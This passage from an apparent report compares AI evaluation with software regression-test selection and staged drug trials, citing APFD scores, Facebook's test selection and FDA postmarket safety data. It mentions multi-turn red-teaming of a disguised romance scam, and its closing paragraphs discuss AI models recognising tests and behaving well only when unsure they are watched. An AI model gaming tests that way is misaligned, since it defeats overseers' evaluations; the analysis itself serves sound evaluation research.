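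Several recommendations concern long conversations. Kumari gives the example of a user who disguises a romance scam, step by step, as help for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, so a test of single questions would miss the intention. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. Under this rule, a model with an independent 2% chance of a bad answer at each turn fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones, so two models' failure rates are comparable only when the conversations are equally long.

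The recommendations include a warning that AI graders can overlook harmful details, favour long answers or prefer models from their own company. They may also pass a harmful response because it contains a warning. In a separate benchmark that Anthropic released in August, an AI model judging proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. A developer that uses AI graders to decide what to investigate next needs people to check some of the responses the graders passed, because no later test will examine them.

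Anthropic distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change caused a difference. Its own cases include both kinds. The fall in harmful actions from 80% to 30% is an observation about different models. The experiment with 80 flawed environments and the trials of Siren's remedies are causal tests, but they concern training and safeguards. As Kumari describes them, the recommendations cover how to design, run and report a test, but not which test to run first. Anthropic has not published a causal test of that choice.

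## Evidence from medicine, software and other industries

Software companies can measure how well they choose tests by having a program pick tests based on past results, running the rest anyway, and counting the faults that the chosen tests missed. In medicine, regulators have decades of records on problems that surfaced only after trials had ended. Both fields are well ahead of AI evaluation in tracking what their tests miss, although ordinary programs and drugs don't behave much like AI models.

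### Putting software tests in order

Large software projects have thousands of regression tests, which check that a change to the code hasn't broken something that worked before. Running them all after every change can take hours, so developers run only some of them or look for an order that reveals faults early, which is called regression test prioritisation. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gregg Rothermel's group studied several early ways of ordering tests, such as starting with those that exercise the most code.

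The usual score for an order is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which dates from a 2001 paper by Rothermel and colleagues:

> APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the first test to reveal each fault) / (number of tests × number of faults) + 1 / (2 × number of tests)

Suppose a project has ten tests and a change introduces two faults, each of which only one test can reveal:

| Order of tests | Positions of the two revealing tests | APFD |
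|---|---:|---:|
| Best possible | 1 and 2 | 0.90 |
| Good | 1 and 3 | 0.85 |
| Random, on average | 5.5 and 5.5 | 0.50 |
| Worst possible | 9 and 10 | 0.10 |

With thousands of tests, 1 minus the APFD is roughly the fraction of the list a developer has to run, on average, to reach a fault, so a score of 0.96 means about 4%. The score counts every fault equally, so an order that finds a misspelt button early and a brake failure late gets the same score as the reverse. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would have to weight the faults by harm.

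### Facebook's Predictive Test Selection

Mateusz Machalica and colleagues described Facebook's system, Predictive Test Selection, in 2018. They trained a fairly simple machine-learning model on a large record of past test results to estimate which tests a new code change was likely to break. According to a summary by Plyusnin and colleagues, the model's inputs included each test's past results, how many people had changed a file and how often, and how closely the test depended on the changed files. Facebook then ran only the tests the model selected.

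The system halved the computing cost of testing code changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

The two rates differ because a bad change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to alert the programmer. If the system had an independent 95% chance of running each failing test, it would miss a change that broke three tests about one time in 8,000, and a change that broke only one test one time in 20. The single-test case is more relevant to AI because a new dangerous capability may show up in only one of an evaluator's tests.

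### How much the past results help

Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, built on Facebook's approach and compared several ways of ranking tests. They used BMW's software for autonomous driving, a code-quality tool called Teamscale, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. They trained their models on older test runs and scored them on the most recent ones, which is how a company would use them. The table gives the APFD:

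| Method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Same model, without each test's failure rate | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Model trained on which tests people edit alongside which code | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

BMW had 6,091 tests. If they were ordered using past results, with a score of 0.96, a programmer would reach a failing test after about 240 tests on average, compared with about 3,000 in random order. This is the clearest evidence from any field covered so far that past results can make testing much more efficient.

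However, part of the gain comes from repeated failures. A test that failed yesterday because of a known fault will often fail again today. A model that ranks this test first gets a high score, even though the result is predictable and so has little value of information. Jungwirth and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the results.

Past failures also don't predict every new one. Of the tests that failed, 39% had no recorded earlier failure. Some of these may have failed before the records began, since the records covered only 60 to 500 days, but rerunning only recently failed tests would still have missed them.

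The method in the last row uses no test results, so it avoids this problem. When programmers change code, they often edit the related tests in the same batch of work, and the model learns those links. It did nearly as well as the failure-trained model, and the difference was statistically significant only for GitLab. It had trouble with broad tests that nobody edits. In two BMW cases where it did worse than random order, the failing test covered much of the code but had not changed during the study. A general safety test that developers wrote once and never edited could end up at the bottom of such a ranking for the same reason.

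### Complete runs in the background

Plyusnin and colleagues work for T-Technologies, which uses a similar system on a mobile app with 6,580 tests. They report that running 15% of the tests finds over 95% of failures. But the company runs at most 50 tests for each change, or 0.8% of the total. In their trial on past data, a selection that small caught about 60% of failing tests, and the results table lists an average of only 47% per change.

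The 50 tests miss around half of the failures, but the company also tests each day's combined changes overnight, so a missed fault may survive for only a few hours before someone finds it. The nightly runs also supply the data for training the selection model. They provide the exploration discussed earlier, because they include tests that the model would have skipped.

At first, the new system took longer than the method it was meant to replace, even though it ran fewer tests. It was better at picking tests that fail, and the company reruns each failure several times to confirm it. The system also has to compile the relevant part of the app before testing it. AI evaluators should expect similar delays, since a surprising result can take much longer to investigate than to produce.

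### Trial phases in medicine

Drug developers test in a fixed sequence, and each result determines whether they pay for the next trial. After laboratory and animal studies, the first trials in people usually give rising doses to a few healthy volunteers. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes what each phase is for. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the pass rates for 2014 to 2023, which imply the following for 1,000 new drugs:

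| Stage | Main question | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough to continue, and at what dose? | 47% | 470 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in a small group of patients? | 28% | 132 |
| Phase III | Does it work at the treatment dose in a larger group? | 55% | 72 |
| Regulator's review | May the company sell it? | 92% | 67 |

The figures come from 10,954 development programmes, with each drug counted once for every disease it might treat, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* The overall success rate is 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. This rate is approximate because most of the drugs in Phase III during those years were not the ones in Phase I. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, warn of biases in this way of counting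 and cite an industry benchmark of 10%.

Testing drugs in phases saves money. If developers sent all 1,000 drugs straight to Phase III, they would need 1,000 large trials instead of 132. But the pass rates don't measure how often the early trials are wrong. Companies rarely run a large trial on a drug that failed a small one, so nobody can count how many good drugs were rejected early. The process is also slow. Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development in 2025 took as long as at any time in the past decade.

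A drug reaches patients only if it passes every trial phase, so an early mistake mostly deprives patients of a useful drug. In the Frontier Model Forum's sequence for staged AI testing, a model that looks weak on the first comparison can skip the later tests, and the developer can then release it. An early mistake there can put a dangerous model on the market.

As in the earlier example, three stages that each catch 90% of dangerous models miss 27% of them if a model can leave testing after any stage that doesn't flag it. A dangerous drug that has to pass three equally good and independent stages has only a 0.1% chance of getting through. The success of drug trials is therefore weak support for letting AI models leave a sequence early.

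### Safety problems after approval

Even drugs that pass every phase of clinical trials often turn out to have problems. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one safety event. The 123 events included 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious label warning) and 59 other safety announcements, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

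The FDA may still have been right to approve that third of new drugs. It withdrew hardly any of them, and a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. But the trials could not reveal every harm. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333, by the rule of three. A six-month trial also provides no evidence about harm that takes five years to develop.

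Some problems take years to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites earlier research in which half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's launch.

Downing and colleagues also looked for features that the FDA could have known about at approval. Events were more common among biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms), psychiatric drugs, and drugs with accelerated approval, which companies can obtain with less evidence of benefit. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline, and less than half as frequent among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days.

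Together, the last two results suggest that speed alone is not the problem. A quick review may mean the evidence was clear, but reviewers who decide just before a deadline may have had doubts and run out of time. AI developers with a fixed launch date could also run out of time to resolve doubts. But these results are only associations, and the FDA may have found more problems with some kinds of drug because it watched them more closely.

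More recent figures for cancer drugs are higher. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of them (69%) later had a safety action, and half of those 36 had their first within 2.2 years. The study also counted ordinary new label warnings, so its 69% is not directly comparable with the 32%.

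### Choosing what to monitor

Downing and colleagues suggested concentrating monitoring on drugs with these risk factors to find problems earlier, as Healio (2017) reported. This would be a test-plan loop, in which the evidence at approval determines how closely regulators watch a drug afterwards. The idea is reasonable, but the researchers identified the risk factors from 222 drugs, so a fair test would be whether those factors predict problems in later drugs.

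*Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that the FDA required at least one follow-up study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012 (88%). A requirement this common does little to separate risky drugs from safe ones, although the studies the FDA asks for can differ a great deal from drug to drug.

South Korea's experience suggests that unselective follow-up can reveal little for the effort it takes. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies that the country required after drugs were approved. Of these, 22 measured effectiveness, and none clearly contradicted the Phase III trials. Several concluded that a drug was well tolerated or that there was no significant new safety information.

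However, none of these studies had a comparison group. Without one, a study can easily miss a modest increase in a common problem such as heart attacks, so finding no increase is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The Korean record is stronger evidence against doing weak studies of every product than against monitoring in general.

### Eight industries and when they test

Microsoft's case studies cover civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The summary of these studies describes how experts in each field see the trade-offs, but gives no figures on harms prevented or money saved. It therefore helps explain why industries test when they do, but is much less useful for judging which industry tests best.

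The aviation, nuclear energy, medical device and pharmaceutical industries require strict tests before release. These tests give strong assurance but cost a lot and adapt slowly. Many of the testing rules came after well-documented failures. Thorough testing in advance makes sense when a single failure can kill many people and the manufacturer can't undo it, as with an aircraft in flight.

Cybersecurity and banking rely more on repeated, adaptive tests. In a bank stress test, a regulator describes a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession, and works out whether banks could survive it. A bank's loans and the economy both change, so the results of a single test would soon be out of date. Regulators can use the results mainly to find weaknesses rather than to justify penalties.

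Some of the possible harms from AI are sudden and irreversible, as in aviation, while the models, their tools and their users change constantly, as in cybersecurity. A developer therefore can't copy either field's approach completely. It has to test for severe misuse risks before release and keep measuring a chatbot's effect on its users' moods.

The genome editing and nanoscience experts found it hard to set general risk thresholds because the risks depend on how the technology is used. Editing a patient's cells and editing a crop raise different questions, even if the technique is the same. This supports the earlier case for testing finished AI systems as well as models.

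The pharmaceutical experts raised a possible trade-off between testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. Under accelerated approval, for example, patients get a drug sooner and regulators gather more of the evidence once people are taking it. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA has moved over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their use. But monitoring can replace an earlier test only if someone carries it out and can act on the result.

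Microsoft's experts also agreed that early choices about testing are hard to scale down or undo. This is a particular worry for AI because models can saturate a benchmark within a year or two. If a law named a specific benchmark, developers could have to keep paying to run it long after it had stopped being useful for comparing models.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Software | Medicines | Advanced AI models |
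|---|---|---|---|
| How often tests repeat | Thousands of runs a month on a large project | A few trials per drug, over years | A few full assessments a year, many small tests |
| Record of faults | Pass or fail, which a rerun can confirm | Official warnings and withdrawals | Scattered incidents, few confirmed dangerous cases |
| Stability of the product | Frequent changes, in small recorded steps | The same drug for decades | Retraining can change many behaviours at once |
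| Reaction to being tested | Only if someone programs it | None, though patients and doctors may react | Possible, and hard to rule out |

GitLab had about 10,000 test runs in 60 days. A developer that releases a model every two months has only six releases a year, far too few to train a program that predicts which major assessments matter. Such a program could work for smaller, more frequent decisions. For example, a company that adjusts a coding agent's tools and instructions every day could use past failures to choose quick tests for each change, then run the full set overnight.

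Medicine is a better guide when releases are rare, because medical researchers pool results across companies. In a sample of 222 drugs, safety events were 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals, but even with that many drugs the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.1. To reach even that precision, AI evaluators would need shared records of many models, using the same definition of a safety problem.

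Those records would also have to be accurate. When Jungwirth and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% of the results in their training data, the model trained on past failures did significantly worse on all three projects. Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, are a serious problem in software. In JabRef, a program for managing references, over 90% of 1,065 failures were flaky. AI results are noisy too, so the habit of rerunning surprising ones before learning from them is worth copying, although rerunning a long agent task costs much more than rerunning a test that takes seconds.

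For the most dangerous capabilities, there may be no confirmed cases to learn from. Evaluators could instead borrow the idea of learning from people's edits, and record which tests experts add or revise when a developer changes the training data, the tools or the safeguards. After a few years, the record might help a new team see which tests usually go with which change. It would reproduce the experts' blind spots, so teams should use it only to add tests to a plan, never to remove them.

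Occasionally running every test is the practice that carries over best. A developer could run a selection of tests on most training snapshots and the full set on one in 20, then count the problems that the selection would have missed. This would give an error rate for the selection, something the Frontier Model Forum's sequence lacks. The rate would cover only harms for which a test exists, and a few complete runs would provide little information about very rare problems.

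AI models change in ways that limit which methods developers can borrow from other industries. In software, the changed lines are on record, and a program can often link them to particular tests. Retraining an AI model changes billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which behaviours will be different. Past results should therefore be a better guide after a small change to an agent's tools than after a new training run. Long follow-up is also hard to apply to AI models, because a model may be out of use before a study as long as Downing's could begin to produce results. Evaluators can still study slow effects on people, such as dependence on chatbots, if they follow users from one model to the next.

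A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, and ordinary software doesn't usually behave differently under test. One exception was the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Someone wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The error rates from regression testing don't account for this possibility, so an AI evaluator can't assume that selecting tests in a similar way would miss as few problems.

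Being in a medical trial can change how people behave. Patients may feel better because they expect to, and doctors may judge a treated patient more generously, so many trials don't tell either group who received the drug. Deployment simulation does something similar for AI by making a test look like ordinary use. But a patient in a blinded trial still knows that there is a trial, and usually has no reason to undermine it. A model trying to pass could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, so even a hidden test would reveal little about what it would do when it was confident that nobody was checking.
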